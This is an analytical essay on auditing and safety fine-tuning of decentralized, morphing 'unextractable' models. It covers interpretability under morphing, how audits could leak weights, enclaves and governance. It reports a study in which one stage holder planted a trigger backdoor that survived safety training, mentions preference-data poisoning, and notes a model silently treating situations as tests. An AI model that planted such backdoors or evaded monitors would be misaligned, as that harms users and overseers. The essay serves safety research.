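Some processors can sign a statement about the software they are running, which is called hardware attestation. It is fast, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) notes that users have to trust the chip maker and its implementation. They also have to trust whoever has the machine. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from its H100 processor's protection. A datacenter can guard against those with locks and staff, but in a protocol network, the contributor who might want to cheat also owns the hardware and keeps it at home or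 in an office.

A cryptographic proof of inference works no matter who owns the machine. The provider publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights, and attaches to each answer a proof that those weights produced it. According to Xia and colleagues, the earlier system zkLLM needed about 800 seconds for one pass over 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves 4,096 tokens from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, at a cost of 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens. Proofs still take 41 to 50 times as long as the computation they certify, but a network could afford to prove a random sample of answers.

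In its current form, *Sable* would not suit an unextractable model. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so the system is for models whose weights are already public. It also requires the provider to serve a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and an auditor would have to test that version. Its most likely next token matches the original's 86.3% of the time. Solberg also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that hides the weights and works on a model with 400 billion parameters. By default, though, each proof covers a single token, and there is no sign that the system could work with weights divided among many parties.

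*NANOZK* may be closer to what a split model needs, because it builds a separate proof for each layer. The holders of each stage could then prove their own part of the computation, provided neighbouring proofs refer to the same activations.

Morphing would still be a problem, because a commitment fixes the weights while morphing keeps changing them. Figures in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) suggest that committing takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. At that speed, one stage of a model the size of Pluralis-8B would take about two and a half to three minutes, several times the 30 seconds between morphing steps. The network could morph less often, but new nodes would then wait longer to receive a stage. Alternatively, it could commit once to the weights that the auditor tested, then prove at each morphing step that the neighbouring stages had applied a matching T and T⁻¹. That may be feasible,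 because current systems handle matrix multiplication well, but the idea is inferred from the two designs and none of these systems includes it.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method, in which the prover commits to all the intermediate results but reveals only some of them for checking. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. Each check reveals a few of the weights. Morphing might limit the harm, since fragments from different steps wouldn't fit together, but nobody appears to have tested this.

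### Evaluators inside a closed company

A company with a complete model can avoid many of these problems by giving evaluators access to it. Casper and colleagues describe ways to do this without leaking the model, such as secure research environments and legal safeguards like those already used for audits in other industries. If the agreed access includes deployment records, the evaluators can also check which model the public is using. They depend on the company's cooperation, but they only have to deal with one organisation.

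Pluralis could have made the same offer for Pluralis-8B, because it held every stage. With its checkpoints, an evaluator could have had every kind of access in the table. No single party holds every stage of a truly unextractable model. The operator could still give an evaluator access to its code, its records and any stages it ran itself. But if contributors held all of a seven-stage model, the evaluator would need at least one holder of each stage to cooperate, and each holder could vouch only for its own stage.

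## Reading the model's internals when their numerical form keeps changing

If one holder of each stage agrees to help an auditor, the auditor could see activations from the whole model. But if the network morphs every 30 seconds, the same sentence produces different numbers at each stage boundary after each morph. Most tools for reading activations assume that the numbers keep their meaning as long as the model stays the same.

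Three such tools are common in interpretability, the study of how models work inside. A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned coefficient and adds the results, giving a sum that indicates whether some property is present, such as the text being about weapons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks each activation down into a few directions from a large learned dictionary, where each direction ideally represents one recognisable concept. In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another and observes how the output changes, to find out which activations cause a behaviour.

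### How much developers rely on reading activations

Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed mainly to explain neural networks completely, which has proved difficult. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why the team now favours work that can improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that a model's written reasoning reveals less than it used to. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only text may miss more. Anthropic already runs monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from complete explanations in a December 2025 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

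The natural language autoencoder is one of the translation tools. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other rebuilds the activation from that description alone. Anthropic used these descriptions to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found that the model sometimes took a situation for a test without saying so, which an auditor who saw only its text would have missed. Researchers still have to interpret the output of older tools such as sparse autoencoders, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

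These tools are useful but far from proven. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to monitoring, describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. An auditor without access to activations would lose some evidence today, and probably more if future models write down less of their reasoning.

### What a morphing step does to a probe

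Long and colleagues do not discuss what morphing does to interpretability tools. The results below are derivations from their definitions, not findings of theirs.

Write an activation at a stage boundary as a row of numbers x and a probe as a column of coefficients w, so that the probe's reading is xw. After a morphing step, the boundary carries xT instead of x, and the old probe gives xTw, which is usually a different number. Replacing w with T⁻¹w restores the reading, because

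xT · T⁻¹w = xw.

For example, if an activation is x = (3, 1) and the probe is w = (1, 0), the probe picks out the first number and reads 3. The matrix T with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) rotates every activation by a quarter turn. The boundary now carries xT = (−1, 3), so the old probe reads −1. The updated probe, T⁻¹w = (0, 1), picks out the second number and reads 3 again.

If the network raised an alarm at any reading above 2, the old probe would miss this case without any error message. In a real model, the old probe is almost useless after a single step. With 2,048 numbers per activation and a random orthogonal T, the cosine of the angle between the old probe and the correct one is typically about 0.02 (1/√2,048), where 1 means perfect agreement. When Long and colleagues applied such transforms to random weight matrices, the cosine similarity between the original and transformed matrices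 was also tightly clustered around zero. A network that relied on probes would therefore have to update them at every step, and should probably also test them regularly on inputs with known answers.

### Autoencoders and patching

A sparse autoencoder uses two sets of directions. The encoder's directions work like thousands of probes, so each one changes from w to T⁻¹w. The decoder adds its directions together to rebuild the activation, so they change as activations do, from v to vT. With both sets updated, the autoencoder finds the same concepts at the same strengths. If T is orthogonal, its reconstruction error also stays the same. Training a new autoencoder after each step instead is unrealistic because it takes far longer than 30 seconds.

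Patching still works if both runs take place between the same two morphing steps, and a forward pass is short enough for that, even over the internet. But an activation stored before a step can't be inserted unchanged after it. If a researcher saved (3, 1) before the step in the example and inserted it afterwards, the next stage would undo a rotation that the stored activation never went through and treat it as (1, −3). Researchers often save a set of activations once and reuse it in many experiments. In a morphing network, they would have to record the set again after every step or convert it.

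Natural language autoencoders would be harder to adapt. A language model that takes in an activation has no short list of coefficients to update, so someone would have to convert each activation back to its earlier form, which requires the whole matrix. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also start both language models as copies of the model under study. Nobody has a complete copy of an unextractable model, so an auditor would have to start from a different model or have the network host the two copies in stages, as it does the original.

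### What stays the same

Morphing does not change many of the values inside a stage. Skip connections carry a running total x, called the residual stream, from layer to layer, and each part of a layer begins by multiplying x by its own weights U. Morphing changes x to xT and U to T⁻¹U, so T cancels out and the product is still xU. Long and colleagues' equations for a transformer layer therefore imply that the inputs to individual neurons stay the same, as do the queries, keys and values, which the attention mechanism uses to work out how much each word should draw on the others. The residual stream does change, even in the middle of a layer, because the design inserts another random matrix between the attention part and the neurons.

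In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) set three neurons in one layer of the open model Llama 3.1 8B to the value 10, and the model reversed the meaning of its answer, for instance by producing "lie" instead of "truth". The same instruction should have the same effect on a morphed copy, because it refers only to the neurons' values and the published design does not reorder the neurons.

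Researchers dispute how much an auditor can learn from neurons. Many turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues as a working hypothesis that the field misread the evidence and that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters.

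*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons on practical tasks in open-weight models. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons partly by what each one adds to the output, and morphing changes the direction in which a neuron writes to the residual stream. However, an auditor could choose the neurons once and keep the list.

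An auditor could also train a probe or a sparse autoencoder on the neurons' values instead of on the residual stream. It would need no updating while the model was in service. It would read more numbers, since a layer usually has several times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and it might miss information that is easier to find in the residual stream. This looks like the simplest remedy, but nobody appears to have tested it on a morphing network.

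Orthogonal transforms also preserve the length of every activation at the stage boundaries and the angle between any two. In the example above, (3, 1) and (2, 0) become (−1, 3) and (0, 2), and multiplying the two activations entry by entry and summing the results gives 6 both times. Common measures of how similarly a network treats different inputs, such as centred kernel alignment, depend only on such products. An auditor could therefore record the similarities among a fixed set of test inputs and measure them again a month later. A difference larger than rounding error would show that someone had altered an earlier stage, though a change that did not affect those inputs would go unnoticed. This check would fail with transforms that stretch some directions more than others.

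This applies to a finished model. During training, the weights also change because the model is learning, which makes a probe go out of date even in an ordinary network. Multiplying by T⁻¹ doesn't correct for those changes, only for the morphing.

### Why repeatable audits endanger the model

An audit is repeatable if someone else can later run the same inputs and compare the results. For an audit of the residual stream, that means recording activations for the same inputs at different times. If X is a table with one activation per row, recorded at time t, then the table for time t′ is

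X(t′) = X(t)T̂,

where T̂ is the bridge matrix. As in the attack with repeated prompts described earlier, anyone with both tables can solve for T̂. The columns of X(t) have to be linearly independent, which takes at least as many activations as each activation has numbers. For Llama 3.2 1B that is 2,048 activations. Every token supplies one, so even a small test set could be enough.

Long and colleagues' reasons for calling that attack impractical do not apply to an audit. An auditor would repeat the inputs on purpose, with the stage holders' help, and screening for suspicious activations would not flag the audit because its activations are genuine.

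To reconstruct the model, a thief would need more than the recordings. They would also need a saved copy of every stage and the bridge matrices for all boundaries where the copies on either side were saved at different times. But an auditor's archive could make old copies of stages useful again, which morphing is designed to prevent. If the archive leaked, or if the auditor cooperated with a few former contributors, the network would lose much of its protection.

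Updated probes also reveal the bridge matrix, but each reveals only part of it. Someone who knows a probe both before and after a change, w and T̂⁻¹w, learns what the matrix does in one direction. If each activation has d numbers, d independent probes determine the whole matrix. A hundred probes at a boundary of Llama 3.2 1B would reveal about 5% of it, or nearly 10% if the thief knows that the transforms are orthogonal. It is unknown whether knowing 10% would greatly reduce the further training needed to repair mismatched stages.

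A sparse autoencoder's dictionary usually contains more than d directions, so an updated copy would normally reveal everything. Withholding that copy from the auditor wouldn't prevent this, because the nodes that run the autoencoder need it. A newcomer who received a stage would also receive its dictionary and could compare it with the original, which auditors might well have published.

Several auditors could also reveal the matrix together without meaning to. If each of ten auditors had 205 different probes at the same boundary, their pooled probes would be enough to reveal it for Llama 3.2 1B. A network would therefore need one limit on probes for all auditors combined.

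Recordings of neuron values don't have this problem when used alone, because they are the same whatever T is. The auditor should still keep them private, because a contributor could combine published recordings with the activations that passed through its own node, and together they might reveal more than either would alone.

### Sending the experiment to the model

Researchers already have software for studying models they can't run themselves. With NNsight, a researcher writes an experiment as a program that reads or changes values inside the model. NDIF, a public research service, runs the program on a model it hosts and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed the system so researchers can also compute gradients, modify weights and run training loops.

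NDIF divides its largest models among many processors. Each holds a slice of the weights but receives the whole experiment. Sharing the whole experiment is harmless when one organisation owns all the processors. In a protocol network, it would show every contributor what the auditor was looking for, so a dishonest contributor could prepare for it. The network could reduce this risk by sending each stage only the part of the experiment it needs to run.

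Petals, the earlier system for volunteers' machines, unlike NDIF sends activations back to the user, who changes them locally and returns them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues object to how much data this moves. With an unextractable model, the user could also collect the recordings that reveal a bridge matrix. NDIF's approach is safer only if the network limits what researchers can save, because NNsight lets them save entire activations.

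A protocol network could adopt a restricted version of this system. The auditor would give a few probes to the holders of each stage, who would run them and report only the readings. At each morphing step, the nodes that know T would update the probes before deleting T. For Llama 3.2 1B, updating a probe takes about 4.2 million multiplications, which a modern GPU can do in well under a thousandth of a second. Long and colleagues measured about 0.05 seconds for a morphing step, 95% of which went into generating the random matrix, so updating a few probes would add very little time.

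But the holders could lie about the readings, and comparing replicas would not catch holders who coordinated their answers. Training new probes would also be awkward, because the labelled examples must all be in the same numerical form. The holders would have to process them all between two morphing steps, convert the earlier ones, or use neuron values instead.

### An audit inside secure hardware

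To use every available tool, an auditor needs the whole model in one place. A secure enclave, which is a sealed part of a processor, could provide this without letting anyone take a copy. It encrypts everything in its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it, and it can issue a signed fingerprint of the software it is running.

In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) used an enclave to test Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Google did not want to hand over the weights, and the evaluators did not want Google to see their prompts. Each side checked the enclave's fingerprint and then uploaded its secrets. The enclave ran only code that both sides had approved. To protect trade secrets, a party could hide parts of its code if they used only functions from an approved list, none of which could send data out.

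The test used ordinary prompts and answers, but a tool that reads activations could run in the same enclave. For an unextractable model, the holder of each stage would upload weights saved between the same two morphing steps, so that the stages fit together. The auditor could then use autoencoders, patching and fine-tuning on a copy that no longer morphs. When an enclave shuts down, the chip destroys its encryption key, which makes the assembled copy unreadable.

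The cost depends mainly on the type of processor. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B in an enclave without a GPU. This cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on ordinary processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and the lack of a GPU accounted for most of the 48-fold difference from the GPU run. Schnabl and colleagues expected that suitable GPUs could reduce the overhead to about fivefold.

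Later figures are much lower. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, puts the overhead of Nvidia's protected GPUs at under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and close to zero for one with 70 billion. Trask and colleagues give less than 5% for their system, though they cite a 2023 Nvidia article for this figure rather than a measurement of their own.

Size is a more serious limit. At 16 bits per weight, a model as large as Pluralis-8B takes up about 17 GB, which fits easily into the 80 GB of the H100 processor that Trask and colleagues used. Covenant-72B would need 144 GB, more than one H100 can hold. Trask and colleagues leave enclaves that span many machines to future work. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists communication between machines among the things that designers of such protection still have to plan carefully. *Hardware-Enabled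 Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) raises the concern that trusted output from one chip may not give auditors enough information about a system that runs on many.

The stage holders would have to trust the chip maker and the company that hosts the machine. Such hardware is still vulnerable to physical attacks, so the machine should be in a datacenter that no contributor controls. Trask and colleagues' test was weaker in this respect because Google owned the model, ran the cloud service and helped verify the enclave's fingerprint. The evaluators also had to accept some Google code they could not inspect.

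The contributors would also take a new risk, because an assembled copy of the model would exist in the enclave, even if nobody could read it. Schnabl and colleagues point out that a single broken enclave can leak everything inside.

### Computing on divided secrets

Multi-party computation replaces trust in a chip with trust that certain people will not collude. Each party receives a random-looking share of the data and computes on that share alone. Take the activation (3, 1) again and split it into (10, −4) and (−7, 5), which add up to it. If two parties each apply the probe (1, 0) to their own share, they get 10 and −7. The sum is the correct reading of 3, and neither party has seen the activation. (Real systems choose the shares at random from a much larger range, so that one share reveals nothing.)

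Steps such as this add little overhead because each party can work alone. The parties have to exchange messages whenever they multiply two secrets together or apply a nonlinear function, and every layer of a transformer contains many of these operations. Long and colleagues reject cryptographic methods for running their network because the computation or communication would be "prohibitive" at scale, but they give no measurements.

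That objection matters less for an audit. A network has to answer customers quickly and at low cost, but an auditor might accept taking several days to run a few thousand inputs. The parties could also run the stages as usual and use shares only to convert activations to the form that the auditor's tools expect, so that nobody saw the bridge matrix. This would take one matrix multiplication per activation. This approach is an inference from the two designs, and nobody appears to have built or timed such a system for an unextractable model.

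### Rebuilding the model by agreement

The holders could also agree in advance on a way to assemble the model, called quorum reconstruction. Between two morphing steps, they would save a copy of every stage, encrypt the copies, and split the key among several trustees so that a set number of them together could recover the key.

Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three trustees should be able to recover it. The holders pick a random line that passes through 7 at x = 0, such as y = 7 + 3x, and give the trustees the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Two points determine the line and therefore the key. One point alone reveals nothing about the key, since a line can connect it to any possible key. A larger quorum requires a curve of higher degree. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime.

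This takes little storage. One encrypted copy of a model the size of Pluralis-8B needs about 17 GB, and each trustee's share of the key is tiny. But it contradicts the purpose of the design. Long defines a protocol model as one from which no actor "or group of actors" can extract a usable copy with less computing power than it would take to train the model again. A quorum of trustees could do so, which means the model would fail this definition from the moment the trustees received their shares, even if they never used them.

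A network could adopt the weaker guarantee that no group smaller than the quorum can extract the model. This protection would depend on who the trustees were. If they were all contributors, they could sell the model together. Adding auditors or public bodies as trustees would make that harder, but convening a large and varied quorum would slow an urgent audit.

Once the trustees hand the assembled weights to an auditor, nothing technical prevents the auditor from keeping a copy. The trustees could avoid this by releasing their shares only to an enclave, after each trustee has checked the enclave's fingerprint. An honest quorum could then allow an audit without giving the model away, though a dishonest one could still assemble the model elsewhere. No one appears to have measured such a scheme. In their own project, Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review delayed them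 more than computing did. Those delays would probably be worse with dozens of contributors instead of two or three organisations, unless the contributors let the trustees act for them.

The entries below for neuron values, multi-party computation and quorum reconstruction are inferences from the designs, and the probe cost is calculated.

| Method | Added cost | Trust required | What remains unextractable |
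| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stage holders report neuron values | Little beyond sending the values | Stage holders report honestly; the auditor keeps the recordings private | The whole model, if the recordings stay private |
| Stage holders update a few probes | About 4.2 million multiplications per probe and morph for Llama 3.2 1B | Stage holders report honestly | The whole model, while the probes number far fewer than d |
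| Secure hardware | Under 7% on a suitable GPU; 48 times the GPU cost in a prototype without one | The chip maker, the host and the approved software | The whole model, unless someone breaks the enclave |
| Multi-party computation | Unmeasured for this purpose; probably high if it covers the whole model | The parties do not collude | The whole model, apart from what the results reveal |
| Quorum reconstruction | Storage for one encrypted copy, plus coordination | The trustees, and whoever receives the assembled model | Nothing against a quorum; nothing against the auditor either, unless an enclave receives the model |

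Neuron values and a few probes would probably be enough for routine monitoring, and a network could provide them without weakening its design much. A full investigation, with fine-tuning and access to every layer, currently seems practical only in an enclave and only for models that fit on one protected GPU. The stage holders or their trustees would have to agree to each investigation, so a network designed to allow them would need to settle the procedure before contributors joined.

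## Safety fine-tuning when each participant can change only one part

If an audit finds that a model gives people dangerous help, developers usually change the model by safety fine-tuning, in which they train it further on examples of how it should respond to harmful or sensitive requests. A company that has all the weights can do this on its own machines. In an unextractable protocol model, each holder can change only its own stage, so the holders have to carry out the training together.

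### Training through the stages

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good answers. It works the same way as the original training. Text enters at the first stage, the last stage computes the loss on the good answer, and each holder updates its own weights using the gradients passed back to it. The holders in between need neither the text nor the answers, and nobody needs the complete model.

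Every stage needs at least one cooperating holder, but some holders can obstruct training more than others because gradients travel from the last stage back to the first. If the holders of the last stage refuse to compute the loss, nobody can train anything. If the holders of the fourth of seven stages process the text but send no gradients back, stages five to seven can still learn, but the first three can't. If the holders of the first stage refuse to update, only their own weights stay unchanged. Pluralis alone ran the last stage of Pluralis-8B, so contributors could not have fine-tuned the shared model without Pluralis.

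All replicas of a stage also have to end up with the same update, or some requests will still pass through the old version.

Safety fine-tuning takes little computing. A safety dataset of 50 million tokens, for example, would be a ten-thousandth of the text that Pluralis-8B was trained on. A network could therefore repeat the fine-tuning several times, which would help in checking it.

### What morphing requires of the optimizer

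The morphing steps described earlier change the weights, and they change the gradients in a different way. When a weight matrix W becomes WT, Long and colleagues show that its gradient G becomes

GT⁻ᵀ,

where T⁻ᵀ is the inverse of T with its rows and columns swapped.

A morph preserves the model's output but changes how the model learns, as the earlier example with V = 3 and U = 4 shows. Suppose the input is 1, the loss falls as the output falls, and training updates only V. The gradient for V is then 4, so one step at a learning rate of 0.01 changes V to 2.96 and the output from 12 to 11.84. After a morph with T = 2, V is 6 and U is 2, so the gradient for V is only 2. One step at the same learning rate changes V to 5.98 and the output to 11.96, a quarter of the earlier reduction.

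Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because T⁻ᵀ equals T, so weights and gradients change in the same way. Long and colleagues derive a correction for other matrices, but over many morphs it requires someone to store the product of every T used so far. Anyone with that product could undo the morphing exactly.

Many optimizers also keep a running average of past gradients, called momentum. At each morphing step, the holders have to multiply it by T⁻ᵀ before they delete T. Muon, the optimizer in Long and colleagues' experiments, needs only this average. Adam and AdamW also need the average of squared gradients, which the holders can't convert when they morph the weights. For example, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same squares, (1, 1). If T rotates both by an eighth of a turn, their squares become (2, 0) and (0, 2). A holder who stored only (1, 1) can't tell which of these is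 correct.

In the GPT-2 experiments, transforms that stretched or shrank directions by up to 1% did no visible harm. With stretching or shrinking of up to about 10%, the final loss rose from 3.28 to 3.66 in the smallest model and from 3.16 to 4.48 in the largest. For large models, the only safe transforms therefore seem to be orthogonal ones, which don't stretch or shrink directions at all, and those that do so only very slightly.

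All these experiments trained models from scratch on web text. Long and colleagues did not fine-tune a finished model under morphing, on safety data or any other data. They also did not test whether Muon works well on a model already trained with AdamW, such as Pluralis-8B. There is no obvious reason it would fail, but a network would have to test it.

A network could use AdamW if it paused morphing during fine-tuning, but this would be risky if nodes kept joining. Under the formula without morphing, the earlier attacker with one node in a thousand has about a 50% chance of collecting every stage during a two-hour pause. This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that the network reassigns every place every 30 seconds. Closing the network to new nodes for those two hours would remove most of the risk, but nodes that dropped out could not be replaced during that time.

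### Adapters

A network could train adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify what a layer computes, and leave the model's own weights unchanged. The most common type, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices, AB, to a large weight matrix. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, an adapter 16 numbers wide adds about 66,000 weights to the original 4.2 million.

Long and colleagues do not discuss adapters, but their algebra implies that adapters would suit a morphing network fairly well. If V writes to a stage boundary, then

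(V + AB)T = VT + A(BT),

so a morph changes B and leaves A alone. The gradient of A also stays the same. Holders could therefore fix B at random values and train only A, with AdamW if they liked, while morphing continued. For a matrix that reads from a boundary, they would fix A and train B. Fixing half of each adapter limits what it can learn, and nobody appears to have tested this in a morphing network.

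Saved adapters would leak information just as the probes in the previous section do. Someone with copies of B from before and after a series of morphs would learn what the bridge matrix does in 16 of 2,048 directions. Holders should therefore avoid publishing updated copies.

A safety adapter also protects people only where the network attaches it. Petals lets users train and share adapters of their choice. If a protocol network offered this as a service, one customer could add a safety adapter while another could train one that removed the model's refusals.

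### Preference tuning and reinforcement learning

After supervised fine-tuning, developers often use methods that teach a model which of several answers is better. In preference tuning, they train the model on pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as preferred. They usually compare the model with a frozen earlier copy, called the reference model, to stop it from drifting too far.

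A split network could store the reference model in stages too, which would double the space needed for weights. Since the answers are fixed in advance, the network could instead run them all through the model once before training and save the probabilities. Preference tuning should then require only moderately more resources than supervised fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning is harder because the model has to write new answers throughout training. A scoring rule rates each answer, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Miahi notes in *RL Post-Training on Macs* that generating answers often takes more than 90% of the time in such runs. A split model generates slowly because each token has to pass through every stage before the next one can start. According to Long, Petals reached up to 6 tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer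 takes almost three minutes.

Pluralis avoided this problem in a run it described in July 2026 by giving every worker the full model. Fourteen Macs in four countries wrote the answers, and a single datacenter GPU did the training. The 8.3-billion-parameter model learned to answer biomedical questions by searching research papers, and its accuracy on new questions rose from 29% to 63%. The trainer published new weights about every ten minutes, and each Mac downloaded only the weights that had changed, typically 82 MB instead of 9 GB. A new worker could download a full copy and start work within about two minutes.

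Each of those Macs therefore had a usable, somewhat compressed copy of the model. Miahi lists this as a limitation, and Pluralis plans to combine the system with Agora and with unextractable models. The combination would make it hard to keep downloads small, because small downloads depend on most weights staying the same between versions, and a morphing step changes nearly all of them. The workers would also need T, or would have to be the stage holders themselves.

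Generating answers within the split network may still be feasible. Judging by its figures, the Mac run used roughly 58,000 different answers of about 1,000 tokens each. At 6 tokens per second, generating them one at a time would take 112 days. Generating a hundred at a time would take a little over a day, if each answer kept the same speed. But slow answers go out of date. Miahi's trainer rejected any answer generated by a model more than three versions old, and the team ran the Macs below their maximum output so that answers would arrive sooner. A split network would have to publish new versions less often or accept older answers.

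A simpler approach to safety fine-tuning may be to generate answers when the network is idle, have people or another model rate them, and then use preference tuning on the stored pairs. The model would learn from slightly outdated examples of its own behaviour, but nobody would need the full weights.

### Who chooses the safety data

Miahi gives an example of how much the choice of training data matters. A correct answer earned the same reward whether the model searched for it or recalled it, and recalling took fewer steps. In an early run, the model almost completely stopped searching. The team fixed this mainly by ensuring that three quarters of the training questions required a search. One small team could make that decision in an afternoon, but in a protocol network someone would have to propose the new mix and the holders would have to accept it.

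Long writes that a model's creators would "collectively establish and maintain decentralized governance" over its development. Participants would receive ownership in proportion to the computing they contributed, and those with more computing would have more influence. Long does not give a voting rule or say who would write the safety data. If votes had followed computing power in Pluralis-8B, Pluralis would probably have had a majority, with an estimated 56% of the capacity. In a network without a dominant member, a few owners of large clusters might decide the votes.

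People who use the model or are harmed by it would get no vote under this arrangement unless they also supplied computers. Long sees an opportunity for smaller countries, since their governments and citizens could contribute computing power and take part in design decisions. However, a country's share of the votes would then depend on its hardware, not on how many of its people the model affected.

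A more immediate problem is that safety changes can reduce contributors' pay. Suppose a network earns $10 million a year and a safety change would cut that by 5% by making the model refuse some profitable requests. A contributor with a 2% share would lose $10,000 a year. The benefits would go mostly to outsiders, so a contributor who cared only about money would vote against the change. Long similarly argues that participants will be reluctant to shut a model down because they would give up their expected profits. Some safety changes would raise revenue, because many businesses want a model that won't embarrass them. The conflict arises over requests that harm other people but not the customer.

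Companies face the same temptation, but their managers can overrule the sales department. In Long's scheme, the people who would lose revenue are the ones who vote. A network could reduce the conflict by letting an independent safety board make certain changes, or by paying contributors a fixed rate for their computing instead of a share of revenue. Both would depart from Long's proposal, and the first would require contributors to commit in advance to installing changes they might dislike.

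Contributors who lose a vote also can't copy the model and retrain it themselves. A minority that wants a stricter model could do this with open weights, but when the weights are unextractable, it can only stay or withdraw its machines.

Publishing the safety data would let everyone inspect it before the vote, which is an advantage over closed development, but inspection might not catch a careful saboteur. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which poisoned preference data planted hidden behaviour in a model. It then examines whether several attackers, each controlling the data for a different phase of training, are more effective together. A network that let different groups choose the data for each phase would need to inspect the data from all phases together as well as separately.

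### Long's argument about malicious fine-tuning

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it to remove its safeguards and pass the result on. Long argues that protocol models largely avoid this danger because nobody can extract the weights. Changes therefore have to go through the network's governance, and "many participants must agree" before anyone can use the model this way.

The argument is mostly right about outsiders. Someone who can only send requests to the model can't retrain it privately, and a harmful version can't spread from one download site to another. A closed model has the same protection as long as its weights don't leak. Customers could still try to get around the safeguards with cleverly worded prompts, which don't require access to the weights. The protection would also fail if the network let customers train adapters without checking what the adapters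 did.

An insider already has the weights of one stage and can change them without asking anyone. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, tested how much harm this could do. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on financial conversations, with the model divided into four stages and a dishonest participant controlling the second. This participant never saw the model's input or output text. It tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger.

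The attack reduced the share of safe responses from 80% to 6% when unsafe requests contained the trigger. The model learned its financial task almost as well as before, so the other participants would have noticed little. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of unsafe prompts, though the same training removed the backdoor created by a cruder version of the attack.

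So one participant in four was enough, without anyone else's agreement. This is serious evidence against Long's claim, but the experiment differs from an unextractable network in important ways. Each stage had a single holder, whereas a real network has replicas that average their weights or can be checked against one another. Averaging would dilute a malicious change, though an attacker could build it up again by repeating it unless the network screened for unusual updates.

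The attacker also prepared the change in advance on a complete public copy of the base model. Ersoy and colleagues consider a public base model the only practical option for decentralized fine-tuning. If an unextractable model were trained from scratch instead, no contributor would have a complete copy on which to prepare such a change. Unextractability may therefore protect against this kind of insider better than it first appears. The insider would need another way to learn which changes to its own stage produce the desired behaviour. A service that trained adapters on customers' data might provide one, because the gradients for that data would pass through the insider's machine.

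Morphing adds little protection against a participant who keeps holding the same part of the model. A change prepared last week no longer fits this week's weights, but a participant who has seen every transform T since then can convert it to fit.

### Defences against tampering

Most defences against dishonest participants come from federated learning, in which many devices train full copies of a model and a server combines their updates. The server can compare the updates and discard outliers. Lu, Dai and colleagues (2023) explained in *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* that this does not work in a single pipeline, because each stage gets its input only from the stage before it. The stage has nothing to compare that input with, so it passes corrupted values on. The paper proposes having a second machine repeat the work and comparing the results.

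That catches cheating very well but takes half of the network's computers. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Pluralis, describes a less demanding method. Trusted verifier nodes sit between the stages and keep running averages of the activations and gradients that pass through. A worker whose values deviate too far gets a warning, and the network bans it after five warnings.

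In one test, a 0.6-billion-parameter model was trained with a quarter of the workers in each stage dishonest. Attacks on the activations raised the final loss from 3.82 to as much as 11.76 without the verifiers, but to no more than 3.85 with them. The verifiers completely missed four kinds of gradient tampering, but these raised the loss only to between 3.89 and 3.99. In the largest test, with 4 billion parameters and 176 workers, the verifiers identified about 69% of the attackers and kept the loss within 0.05 of normal training.

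These results are good evidence that a training run can be kept on track, but much weaker evidence about safety. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that an attacker who stays below the detection threshold can change the final model's loss only slightly. But Ersoy's backdoor also hardly affected the loss, and it still made the model answer almost every unsafe request that contained the trigger. Dolatabadi and colleagues state that their method does not address backdoors.

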